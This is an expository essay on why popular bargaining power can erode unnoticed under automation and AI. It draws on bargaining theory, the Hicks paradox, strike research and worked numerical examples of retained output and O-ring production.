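# Why declining popular bargaining power is hard to perceive before it is gone

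## What popular bargaining power is and what it rests on

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more by refusing them than by granting them. Workers have it over employers who need their labour, and citizens have it over governments that need their taxes, service and obedience. Popular bargaining power is the kind that large numbers of ordinary people hold together. They seldom use it, so its size is mostly guesswork. Automation can shrink it while people keep the same jobs at the same pay.

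### Two sides who need each other

In the simplest bargain, two sides both gain from a deal but disagree about how to divide the gain. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses the example of a house sale. The owner would sell for anything above £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they have £20,000 to share. If both are equally keen to settle, they will probably meet at £60,000. Wage bargaining works the same way. Each side's fallback is what it would get if they reached no agreement and cooperation stopped, and neither side will accept a deal that leaves it with less.

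Economists have a standard rule for where the terms end up: each side gets its fallback plus a share of whatever the agreement adds. Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, a set of university lecture slides, derives it for two players dividing a pie. For a workforce and an employer, let T be what they produce together, W the workers' fallback, E the employer's fallback, and β (a number between 0 and 1) the workers' share of the gain. Then:

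workers' income = W + β(T − W − E)

Suppose a factory makes goods worth 100 a week after the cost of materials. In a stoppage, the workers would have 20 a week from a strike fund and odd jobs, and the employer would make 10 a week by selling off stock. Agreement therefore adds 70 to their combined income. If they split that 70 evenly, the workers get 55 and the employer gets 45.

Now suppose the employer installs machines that a few supervisors could run alone, keeping up half of normal output during a strike (this share is the retained output). The employer's fallback rises to 50, agreement adds only 30, and the same even split gives the workers 35.

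| | Before | Half of output survives a strike | Nearly all of it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' fallback | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Employer's fallback | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Gain from agreement | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Workers get | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Employer gets | 45 | 65 | 80 |

The factory produces the same value of goods in all three columns, and the example doesn't require the employer to dismiss anyone. The pay in the table is what the two sides would agree on if they renegotiated, so under an existing contract even the wage would stay at 55 for a while. But if the union asked for 55 again, the employer would get 45 by agreeing and 50 by sitting out a strike. The employer would therefore prefer the strike, and threatening one would no longer secure the old wage.

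Muthoo traces β mainly to patience and tolerance for risk. The side that can wait longer gets more of the gain, so poor people tend to do badly in negotiations, and a big strike fund or a full warehouse is worth having even if nobody uses it. His example is the year's worth of coal that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board stockpile to defeat the miners' union.

He also separates what a side lives on during a dispute from what it could get by walking away for good. The option to walk away strengthens a side's position only if it beats the deal already on offer. In the house sale, a rival bid of £59,000 doesn't help an owner who can already get £60,000, because the buyer knows she won't take it. A rival bid of £61,000 would help, because the buyer would have to match it.

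In the factory example, a plan to replace the whole workforce permanently is no threat if it would earn the employer 44 a week, because the employer already makes 45 under the original deal. If it would earn 46, it starts to determine the terms. So machines that keep a plant running through a strike should gradually worsen workers' terms, but machines that could replace the workers outright should have no effect on those terms until they are good enough, and then affect them a great deal. Real employers aren't this exact, and the arithmetic assumes that both sides know all the numbers, which they usually don't in a real dispute.

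### How much a refusal hurts and how many people join it

The example treated the workforce as one person. A real workforce has to act together, so its leverage has two parts: how much a refusal would hurt, and how many people would join it and stay out. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, likewise argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions disobey and how much the rulers depend on them. Leverage is more like the product of the two parts than their sum. Indispensable workers have no leverage in practice if they all turn up the next morning, and a million united people gain none by withholding work that nobody needs.

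The sociologist Erik Olin Wright supplied the usual terms for a similar distinction. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) uses "structural power" for the power workers have simply because of their position in the economic system, as when labour is scarce or a particular group holds a strategic place in a key industry. "Associational power" comes from forming collective organisations, above all unions and parties, but also works councils and sometimes community groups. Structural power corresponds roughly to how much a refusal would hurt, and associational power to how many people would join it. The match is loose because a labour party can win a law without anyone stopping work, and because, as Wright notes, structural power may influence associational power.

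Structural power itself has two parts, which can move in opposite directions. In *Forces of Labor*, Silver (2003) calls them marketplace bargaining power, which comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or some way of living without a wage, and workplace bargaining power, which comes from being able to cause a stoppage that spreads. The assembly line reduced workers' marketplace power but increased their workplace power. Employers no longer needed craftsmen and could hire people with no industrial experience, but a small group of workers at the right point on the line could now halt a plant, and a strike at a plant making a key part could halt a whole corporation. Observers in the early twentieth century saw the lost skills and were certain that labour movements were finished. People came to believe that the assembly line had strengthened labour only after the mass-production unions had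 won.

Today's automation could weaken either the structural or the associational part of workers' power. On the structural side, the law professor Cynthia Estlund, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, argues that workers are strong when other jobs are easy to find and their leaving would cost the employer a lot, and that technology able to replace them erodes this strength. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that associational power is weakened too, because software used to set pay, screen applicants and monitor performance splits workers into individual cases faster than they can organise a response.

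Employers also sometimes pay well without being threatened. They may pay above the going rate, which economists call paying an efficiency wage, because it discourages slacking. Wright's main thesis is that once workers' organisations pass a certain strength, growing stronger can benefit employers too, because strong unions help with training and make their members more willing to accept new technology. High pay is therefore weaker evidence of leverage than it seems.

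### What people have been able to withhold

Employers have needed people's labour, skill and judgement. Governments have needed taxes, most of which depend on somebody's work. They have also needed soldiers, factory workers to supply those soldiers in industrial wars, and clerks, engineers and police to carry out decisions. And they have needed everybody else to comply, since no government can post an officer at every door. Frances Fox Piven, in the American Sociological Review (2008), extends this to people who seem to have nothing to bargain with, such as the unemployed, because others depend on them to keep to the norms of civic life.

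Non-cooperation is the collective refusal to work, pay, serve or obey, and the strike is its workplace form. Gene Sharp built his account of politics on it. He argued that rulers get all their power from their subjects' cooperation, and lose it if enough people withhold that cooperation for long enough. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay by Brian Martin, ties this account to the idea of consent. Sharp attached conditions to his thesis. The refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment, and people need independent organisations through which to act, because a government can deal with isolated individuals one at a time.

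Historical evidence supports the idea that people gain rights when their states need them. Silver argues that as rivalry between the great powers grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, workers became more important to their states, both in arms factories and at the front. Workers still had to fight for their rights, but their importance gave them an advantage in militant struggles, and states tried to secure their loyalty by expanding their rights as workers and citizens.

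Most leverage is never used in open conflict. Sharp writes that political power may be held as "a reserve capacity" that has influence merely by existing. Latent leverage is power of this sort, a credible threat that nobody is currently carrying out. The threat has to be credible because one that the other side knows to be empty changes nothing. Piven uses "latent" a little more broadly. She thinks nearly everyone has potential power over the people who depend on them, and that it "usually remains latent" because using it is hard. People have to recognise that others depend on them, organise, break rules that were partly designed to stop them, and get through a stoppage that hurts them too. Their potential power gives them little bargaining power until the other side believes they could do all this.

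Piven was optimistic in 2008 because she thought long supply chains and just-in-time production had given more people more places to cause disruption. But she explicitly assumed that dominant groups still need contributions from the people below them. Globalisation, her subject, moved those contributions around the world, whereas automation could remove the need for some of them. To that extent, her reasons for optimism don't apply to automation.

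### The claim in three parts

The worry about declining leverage bundles together three statements:

1. Leverage can fall without visible signs.
2. People tend to overrate what they have left.
3. They tend to discover the loss too late to bargain.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. A workforce might not notice that it is losing leverage, yet be too pessimistic to ever overrate its position. Or it might overrate its position for years but realize this while it still has some leverage.

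The statement about visible signs would be false if pay, jobs or some other published figure reliably tracked leverage, but employment totals don't seem reliable enough. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a system can take over selected tasks while the jobs remain. It cites research on German manufacturing in which robots displaced workers without a comparable fall in total local employment, because service jobs helped offset the losses and fewer young people entered manufacturing. It also cites American research that found visible losses of both jobs and wages in the areas most exposed to robots. So a decline can be hidden, but not every decline is. These findings also concern employment, which is at best a stand-in for leverage.

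If leverage is hard to see, people could either overrate or underrate it. The early verdict on the assembly line, for example, was too pessimistic. Anyone who thinks people overrate their leverage more often than they underrate it has to explain why.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, describes an older scholarly view in which automation first displaces workers or lowers their wages, and political conflict over compensation starts only afterwards. If workers lost their leverage along with their jobs, they would be asking for compensation with little left to withhold. The paper also draws on newer research in which citizens express preferences about slowing technological change, regulating AI and protecting work. Some people are evidently thinking beyond compensation, though their preferences don't bind anyone as a contract or a law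 would.

The timing problem could be sharper for governments. *Position* (2026) argues that legislators should tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. TIME's essay *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, which calls work most people's "primary bargaining chip," explains why that incentive could weaken: a government that no longer needs its people for revenue may have little reason to invest in them.

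All this matters now because of AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may come to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture. If the paper is right, employers and governments will have better fallbacks in many places at once, and people who lose their leverage in one trade can't count on finding it again in another.

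## Why a threat that is never carried out leaves little evidence of its strength

Bargaining power is an ability, and people keep an ability while they aren't using it. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "power", "ability" and "capacity" among the words they have used for them. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking is still fragile, because "fragile" describes what would happen if someone dropped it. Similarly, a workforce's "leverage" describes what its employer would lose if the workforce stopped working.

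In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss calls the mistake of equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy". He also warns against equating power with the resources behind it. Both mistakes are easy to make when measuring leverage, because strikes, union members and strike funds are easy to count. A union that hasn't struck for twenty years may still be able to close the plant. Another may have ten thousand members and a full strike fund but no way to stop production.

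Workers can't test the strength of a strike threat without striking. A glassmaker can break a few glasses from each batch to find out how fragile they are, but workers have no spare workplace to experiment on. They would have to lose pay and perhaps risk their jobs, and the result would hold only as long as the plant stayed the same.

### Concessions made in advance

The political scientist Carl Friedrich devotes a chapter of *Man and His Government* to influence and what he calls "the rule of anticipated reactions", which is that people adjust their conduct to how they expect others to respond. An employer who expects a pay freeze to cause a strike raises pay instead. The workers' leverage produces the raise, but there is no threat, refusal or dispute to record.

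Even the economist W. H. Hutt, who attacks unions in *The Strike-Threat System*, argues there that the expectation of strikes shapes what employers offer more than strikes themselves do.

Workers anticipate reactions too, and may not make a demand if they expect the employer to refuse it and win the strike that follows. So a plant can go years without a dispute either because the employer keeps offering enough to prevent one or because the workers have given up asking. Pay levels might help distinguish the two cases, but efficiency wages and old contracts make them an unreliable guide.

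### The Hicks paradox

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks gave a reason to doubt that strikes happen only when workers are strong, or only when they are weak. If either were true, we could at least infer something about workers' strength from the number of strikes.

Hicks imagined an employer working out the highest wage it would pay to avoid a strike of each possible length. The longer the strike it expects, the more it will pay. The union's members would stay on strike only so long before accepting any given wage, and the higher the wage, the sooner they would accept. At one wage, the longest strike the workers would endure is just long enough to make the employer pay. Hicks called this the highest wage that skilful negotiation can get. If the union asks for more, the employer will prefer a strike, and if it asks for less, its negotiators have done badly.

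If both sides knew all this, they could agree on that wage immediately. In the factory example from the previous section, before the new machines arrived, an agreement was worth 70 a week more to the two sides together than a stoppage, so a four-week strike would cost them 280 in total. If they signed the same terms on the first day instead of after the strike, they would have that 280 to share.

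The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), explains why strikes are hard to theorise about. If a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the two sides could use it to agree on that outcome in advance, without a strike. Economists call this the Hicks paradox.

Hicks explained most strikes as the result of faulty negotiation. The union's leaders think the employer will give way, the employer thinks the workers can't hold out long enough to make giving way worthwhile, and they end up in a strike because their estimates differ. In his view, "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible".

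Hicks expected well-run unions to strike rarely and settle quickly when they did. He thought that, within wide limits, the more peaceful a union's policy was, the more influence it would have on wages. But "weapons grow rusty if unused," he wrote, so able leaders will strike occasionally to stay in practice and remind employers of the union's power. Strikes can also happen when leaders get the best deal available but fail to persuade their members to accept it.

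On this account, strikes are a sign of disagreement about a union's strength. If everyone knows how strong a union is, it gets terms to match without striking, good ones if it is strong and poor ones if it is weak. You'd expect industrial peace in both cases.

Two sides can reach a peaceful settlement even if both are wrong about how much a strike would hurt. Suppose a company has installed equipment that could run most of a plant through a strike, but neither the managers nor the union has realised this. They will sign the contract that would make sense if the plant still depended on its workers. Because their estimates of the damage agree, there is no strike to show that they are wrong. A dispute becomes more likely when one side revises its estimate and the other doesn't.

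### Strikes as a way of finding out

Since the 1980s, economists have mainly tried to solve the Hicks paradox by treating strikes as a costly way of revealing something that one side knows and the other doesn't. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compared three families of such models (screening, signalling and attrition) with research findings on strikes in the United States and Canada.

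In a screening model, the union doesn't know how profitable the employer is, and the employer has a reason to plead poverty even when it is profitable. So the union starts by demanding a high wage. A very profitable employer accepts, because a strike would cost it more than a lower wage would save. A less profitable one refuses, endures a strike, and later settles for a lower wage. Similarly, in signalling models, the employer proves that it can't pay much by enduring a costly delay. In a war of attrition, each side knows its own costs from the dispute but not the other's, and each holds on in the hope that the other will give up first.

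In *Why Are There Strikes?*, a review of this literature, Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) raise several objections. A poor employer could open its books. Once the poorest employers did that, slightly richer ones would want to do the same to avoid being mistaken for the very rich, and soon little would be left to hide. Workers may also already know a good deal about the firm's finances from pooling what they see on the job. And in screening models, strikes shrink to almost nothing if the union can make new offers in quick succession, so anyone using these models has to explain why it can't.

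The evidence for asymmetric information models of strikes is mixed. Tracy, in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, found some support for them in major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977. The models predict that longer strikes tend to end in lower wages, but David Card's test on Canadian wage contracts, published in 1990, found no clear tendency of this kind.

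Still, the objection about opening the books is weaker when the unknown is how much a firm could still produce during a strike. Company accounts show profits, but not how a plant would run with only supervisors in it, and the managers may not know that themselves until they have to try.

In a different kind of model, it is the union's own members who don't know what the employer will pay. Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969), in *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity*, argue that wage negotiations involve three parties, because the union's leaders and its members have to be treated separately from each other as well as from management. The leaders know roughly what the employer will pay. The members may expect much more, and leaders who sign for less risk a rejected contract or an accusation of selling out. So the leaders may prefer to call a strike, even though it is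 against the members' interests. As the members go without pay and the employer doesn't give in, their expectations fall until the leaders can safely sign.

Ashenfelter and Johnson write the smallest raise that members will accept after a strike of length S as:

acceptable raise = y\* + (y₀ − y\*)e^(−τS)

Here y₀ is the raise the workers insist on at the start, y\* is the lowest raise they would ever accept, and τ is how quickly a strike lowers their expectations. Suppose they first insist on 10 percent, would never accept less than 2 percent, and lose half of the remaining gap every four weeks. They would then settle for 6 percent after four weeks and 4 percent after eight.

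The employer has to decide whether waiting out a strike would save more than it costs. On a wage bill of 100 a year, cutting the raise from 10 percent to 4 saves 6 a year, or 18 over a three-year contract. If a stoppage costs 5 a week, an eight-week strike costs 40, so the employer should pay the 10 percent straight away. If new machinery reduces the cost to 1 a week, the same strike costs only 8, and the employer does better by waiting.

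Some employers seem to weigh the cost of a strike against the cost of a settlement. Ashenfelter and Johnson quote the Ford Motor Company's 1967 report to shareholders, which described the settlement of a United Auto Workers strike as "the lowest possible combination of strike costs and settlement costs".

Their model also predicts fewer strikes when unemployment is high, because members then expect less, and their data fit this prediction. A year with few strikes may therefore reflect a bad job market. The model is an incomplete solution to the Hicks paradox, though. Chun and colleagues point out that it lets only the employer choose its best course, while the union mechanically follows a schedule of falling demands.

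If Ashenfelter and Johnson are roughly right, union leaders could foresee a loss of leverage and still be unable to convince their members of it until the members had gone on strike and lost pay.

### Why peace fits both strong and weak unions

Pantsios and Polachek (2017) show that raising the cost of strikes can have ambiguous effects on how often they happen when the two sides' costs rise unequally. Economists have argued that costlier strikes should be rarer because people take more care to avoid expensive mistakes, but this may not hold when costs rise unequally. Automation would usually change the costs unequally, since it makes a stoppage cheaper for the employer while workers still have to pay rent.

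Workers can be in a dispute with their employer even when they aren't on strike. Cramton and Tracy (2002) explain in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that workers in many countries can stay at work under an expired contract while their union negotiates a new one. Economists call this a holdout. During a holdout, workers can pressure the employer by working to rule, which means doing only what the old contract requires.

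In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union chooses a strike if the old wage is low enough and a holdout otherwise. Unexpected inflation makes strikes more likely because it reduces the real value of the old wage, and a strong local job market makes them more likely because strikers can find other work. The number of strikes can therefore rise or fall a great deal while the number of disputes hardly changes.

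A reputation for toughness can also prevent strikes long after it was earned. Chun and colleagues describe a model in which some unions and employers are tough by nature and others imitate them for a while to get better offers later. Strikes happen early in the relationship, and after that a side that has proved its toughness doesn't need to prove it again. This could work well for decades if the plant stayed the same. But a reputation that workers earned when the plant couldn't run without them is poor evidence of their strength once it can, and while there are no strikes, nobody has a reason to check whether the reputation is still accurate.

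The following example uses invented numbers to estimate how much a decade without a strike should reassure a union about its strength. A union counts as strong if a strike would stop most of its employer's output, and weak if most of the output would continue. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and that a strong union has a 95 percent chance of getting through a given year without a strike. A weak union has a 90 percent chance, perhaps because employers are more willing to provoke a weak union.

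The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then about 60 percent for a strong union and 35 percent for a weak one. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the observer should put the probability that the union is strong at 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.35), or about 63 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 41 quiet years.

Now suppose the union strikes and most output continues. The chance of that result is 5 percent if the union is strong (it might have picked a week when the warehouse was full) and 80 percent if it is weak. The probability that the union is strong therefore drops from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

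| Evidence | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability that the union is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Ten years without a strike | 0.60 | 0.35 | 63% |
| Then a strike through which output continues | 0.05 | 0.80 | 10% |

The last row counts only the result of the strike as evidence, not the fact that it happened. Under these assumptions, a weak union is twice as likely as a strong one to strike in any year, and including that would lower the figure to about 5 percent. If the strike had stopped most output instead, the last row would show 89 percent. One strike can therefore provide far more evidence than a decade without one, whether it succeeds or fails.

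If a strong union has a 95 percent chance of going a year without a strike and a weak one has a 90 percent chance, quiet years are weak evidence of strength because the two chances are so close. They could easily be reversed, since a weak union might be too frightened to strike. In that case, ten quiet years would lower the probability that the union is strong from 50 to 37 percent. To interpret the strike record, a reader would first need to know which kind of union is quieter, and the theories of strikes don't settle that.

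The example also assumes that the union's strength never changes. Suppose instead that at the end of each year, a strong union has a 5 percent chance of becoming weak because of some change in the equipment. After ten quiet years, the probability that the union is strong would be about 40 percent, lower than at the start. Someone who ignored the possibility of change would have become more confident that the union was strong from the same evidence.

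### What American strikes have shown

*Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) reports that the number of US workers taking part in strikes fell by 90 percent from 1970 to 2000, as unions weakened. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same families over many years, strikers' wages rose by 5 to 10 percent before the 1980s, but after that strikers gained nothing on average. Other surveys and a set of union contracts showed the same pattern for hours and benefits.

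Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute the change partly to broad shifts in the labour market and partly to worsening labour relations, signalled by the federal government's defeat of the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. They don't isolate automation as a cause, but the case is still relevant here because the value of striking fell a long way.

Rosenfeld (2006) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Desperate measures*. He obtained previously unreleased records of nearly every authorised stoppage in the country from 1984 to 2002 and matched them to wage data by industry and region. He tested whether pay in an industry and region rose after a year with more strikes, allowing for nationwide changes and lasting differences between industries. Pay did not rise, even where unions were still fairly well established.

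This method has an advantage over following the strikers themselves. If a strike at one firm frightens its neighbours into raising pay, comparing strikers with other workers will miss some of the benefit, but average pay in the industry will include it. However, the method can only detect effects that vary with the number of strikes. If a union were so feared that it never had to strike, its influence wouldn't appear in the estimated effect of strikes.

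The effect of an unused strike threat might appear in the estimate for union membership, and Rosenfeld found that higher membership still went with higher pay. Perhaps employers still feared unions regardless of how often they struck. Or perhaps unions were benefiting partly from terms they had won when strikes still worked. A wage premium can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to a union deciding what to ask for next.

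Researchers took a long time to document the change. Traynor and Fichtenbaum estimated in *The Impact of Post-PATCO Labor Relations on U.S. Union Wages* (1997) that union wage growth had slowed from 1981 onwards. PATCO was the controllers' union. Their finding appeared about sixteen years after the change, Rosenfeld's after twenty-five, and Massenkoff and Wilmers's after more than forty.

Missing data caused part of the delay. Rosenfeld explains that budget cuts led the Bureau of Labor Statistics to stop collecting figures on strikes involving fewer than 1,000 workers in 1982, just after the controllers' defeat. These smaller strikes made up more than nine in ten of all strikes.

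These are publication dates, and workers may have understood much sooner. The collapse in strike participation suggests that many did, since workers tend to stop striking when strikes stop working. But unemployment, shrinking unions and a switch to holdouts could also have reduced strikes, so the collapse doesn't prove that unions had judged their loss correctly.

### Why the strikes that happen are a poor sample

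More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg's *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity* (2026) uses about 90,000 news articles, state records and other sources to identify 745 strikes by American schoolteachers between 2007 and 2024. It compares pay in districts that had strikes with pay in districts that never did. In the five years before a strike, pay in the two groups moved almost in parallel. By the fifth year after it, teachers in the striking districts were getting about 6 percent, or $7,629 a year, more in pay and benefits than they otherwise would have.

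Most of these strikes were short, most commonly a single day. Lyon and colleagues suggest that one day is enough to send parents looking for childcare and put pressure on officials. Unlike companies, school districts have no profits to protect, and a strike can persuade voters and legislators to provide more money.

American workers as a whole didn't lose the ability to gain from strikes, and an average for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one group. Teachers account for much of the recent revival in striking. According to New Labor Forum, about 375,000 of the 475,000 workers who struck in 2018 worked in education.

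However, the 6 percent does not measure teachers' leverage in general. Lyon and colleagues count an action as a strike only if it led schools to cancel classes. This definition is sensible for their purposes, but it leaves out any walkout that the district covered with substitutes. In the terms of the worked example, their list contains only strikes that stopped output.

Teachers also choose when to strike. Lyon and colleagues found that strikes raised pay by as much as 17 percent after four years in states where teacher strikes are illegal, but the estimates for states where they are legal were small and slightly negative. A likely explanation, which the researchers suggest, is that teachers who face penalties strike only when they have an unusually good case. Striking districts in those states started out with lower relative pay and spending than striking districts elsewhere.

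Selection could have biased the earlier findings in the opposite direction. Rosenfeld notes that unions in his period may have struck only in desperate circumstances, such as a plant closure or a severe pay cut. A strike that prevented a 10 percent cut would seem to have achieved nothing, because wages would be the same before and after it. If unions had struck for raises in the 1970s and against cuts in the 1990s, measured gains would have fallen even if their leverage hadn't. That probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but it makes the size of the loss in leverage uncertain.

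The choice of comparison districts can also distort the estimate. When one district has a strike, the school board next door may raise pay to avoid having its own. When Lyon and colleagues compared striking districts only with others in states that had strikes, the estimated gain fell to 3 percent. When they used only states without strikes, it rose to 8 percent. Concessions made in advance would produce this pattern, because they would raise pay in the districts meant to show what happens without a strike. Other differences between the states could also explain some of it.

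Lyon and colleagues ask why teachers don't strike more often if strikes pay so well. Perhaps an occasional strike makes the threat credible enough for most unions to get what they want without one. But strikes take a lot of organising and can turn a community against its teachers, and in many states the penalties may be enough to prevent them. If teachers in a district have never struck, it could be because the board gives way early or because the teachers don't dare to strike.

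## How automation weakens a strike before jobs or pay fall

New machinery can make a strike cheaper for an employer long before it changes anyone's job. Three quantities are enough to show how. Retained output, s, is the share of normal output that survives a strike. The margin, m, is what it earns on a normal day: sales minus all the costs that rise and fall with output, wages included. The last quantity, c, is the extra cost of running without the strikers. It covers things like managers' overtime, agency staff and botched work, minus the wages the strikers would have earned for the same output. Then:

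daily loss = (1 − s) × m + c

Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers on $200 a day and a normal margin of $100,000 a day. At first, the plant can't run without them. Then the company installs controls that would let supervisors and temporary staff produce half the normal output during a strike, at an extra cost of $10,000 a day. Better controls later raise the share to nine-tenths for the same extra cost.

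| | Nothing runs | Half keeps running | Nine-tenths keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Daily wage | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Retained output (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Employer's daily loss in a strike | $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Strike length that costs as much as a $10 raise | 75 days | 125 days | 375 days |

The last row assumes a three-year contract with 250 working days a year, so a raise of $10 a day for everyone would cost $7.5 million. In the first column, the employer should grant the raise if it expects a strike of more than 75 working days. In the third, it should grant the raise only if it expects a strike of more than 375 working days. The strike threat has lost 80 percent of its force, though the payroll and staff list have not changed.

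With the best controls, the company would make $80,000 a day without its workers and makes $100,000 with them, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone and little reason to fear a strike. People keep their jobs as long as their employer does better with them than without them, but their leverage depends on how much better. That gap could shrink from $100,000 a day to $1,000 before anyone lost their job.

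Companies don't normally publish s, though a union can estimate it. s can also change during a strike. Supervisors can run a refinery for a month, as they did at Shell, but they may get tired, and repairs pile up. If s starts at 0.9 and drops by one percentage point each working day, it will be 0.6 after 30 working days, and the daily loss will have risen from $20,000 to $50,000.

### Tasks that add up and tasks that depend on each other

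When ten people pick apples, the harvest is the sum of what each person picks. If the orchard's owner buys a machine that picks as much as one of them, s, the share of the work that machines can do, rises from 0 to 0.1. Each further machine adds another 0.1, so the pickers' leverage falls gradually.

A canning line is different if every step is a bottleneck task, one without which the rest of production stops. Suppose the line has ten steps. After the owner automates nine, the workers on the tenth can still stop everything, so s is still 0. When the owner automates the tenth, s jumps to 1. While only the tenth step still needs workers, perhaps a tenth of the original workforce holds the stopping power that all of it used to share. The people whose steps were automated have none, and can only hope that the remaining group will strike on their behalf.

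Much skilled work is closer to the canning line. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe. Economists call this O-ring production, a term from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer that refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, "this increases the value of the remaining human links".

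Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time a machine saves them on their remaining tasks. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

Suppose a worker has eight hours to divide among four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the four qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each, her output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine then does one task as well as she did, she can spread her eight hours over the other three, and output rises to about 38. Once machines do three of the tasks, she spends all eight hours on the fourth. Ignoring her wage and the cost of the machines, it isn't worth replacing her on that task until a machine can do it at quality 8.

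But the machine might still cover her task during a strike, though less well than she does. The table shows what would happen as the machine improves, assuming it is equally good at all four tasks.

| Quality of the machine | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 64 | 512 | 1,728 | 2,744 | 4,096 |
| Output while she is on strike | 16 | 256 | 1,296 | 2,401 | 4,096 |
| Output lost | 48 | 256 | 432 | 343 | 0 |
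| Retained output | 25% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 100% |

She does the same job for the same eight hours until the last column. Retained output rises throughout, but at first there is so much more output to lose that her strike becomes nine times as damaging. It does the most damage when the machine's quality is 6, and none by 8. A worker who saw her employer grow more dependent on her would have good reason to feel strong shortly before she lost all her bargaining power. She would have even less warning if the machine couldn't do her task at all until it could do it well.

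Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even when machines improve smoothly. Firms could then automate a group's last essential task at the same time as several less important ones.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that "exposure" scores, a popular measure of what AI will do to jobs, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. These scores rate each task by whether AI could do it and then add up the ratings. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) likewise finds that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do.

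A union could overestimate or underestimate its leverage if it relies on exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job could be automated but not how much production depends on each part. Workers in a job that is 90 percent exposed can still halt production if it depends on the other 10 percent. Automating only 10 percent of a job could remove most of the workers' leverage if production depends on that part.

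### Why a small group can ask for a lot

The Hicks–Marshall rules of derived demand explain when a group of workers can raise its pay without losing many jobs. Alfred Marshall worked out the original version, and Hicks refined it. As St John (2025), in *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs*, sets them out, an employer will cut few jobs in response to a raise if:

- the workers are hard to replace
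- customers keep buying when the product's price goes up
- the supply of possible substitutes can't expand easily
- the workers' pay is a small part of total costs

The last rule helps the workers who remain on a mostly automated line. If their wages are 2 percent of costs, doubling their pay raises the cost of the product by only 2 percent.

Hicks showed that this rule has an exception. In the standard textbook formula, which assumes that the employer can buy as much machinery as it likes at a fixed price, the percentage of jobs lost for each 1 percent rise in wages is:

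(1 − v)σ + vη

Here v is labour's share of costs, σ is how easily the employer can replace people with machines, and η is how strongly sales respond to price. A smaller v protects jobs only if η is larger than σ, that is, if customers can switch products more easily than the employer can replace people with machines.

Suppose a group of workers' wages make up 60 percent of production costs (v = 0.6), the elasticity of substitution between their labour and other inputs is 0.2 (σ), and the price elasticity of demand for the product is 0.5 (η). A 10 percent raise then reduces their employment by about 3.8 percent. If automation of other tasks cuts v to 0.1, the same raise reduces it by only 2.3 percent. But if a new machine can then do these workers' task and σ rises to 2, the reduction is 18.5 percent. Automation therefore strengthens the workers' position while it replaces other people's tasks,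 but weakens it greatly once machines can do theirs.

These rules describe what an employer does in the months or years after a raise, while s describes what it can do this week. An employer may have no substitute for its electricians now but plenty within two years. The electricians could then win a raise by striking and later lose their jobs because of it.

### Pay after AI can do all the essential work

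*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models what happens to wages when machines can do every kind of work. It assumes that people learn how to do all valuable work with computing power ("compute") at some finite cost, which is Restrepo's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work (which he called accessory work in an earlier draft). Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and policing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, literature, the work of judges and, he suggests, academic economics.

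The bottlenecks that limit growth over decades aren't quite the same as the tasks that would halt production this week if workers stopped doing them. A judges' strike, for example, could cause chaos even if the economy could grow forever with the same number of judges.

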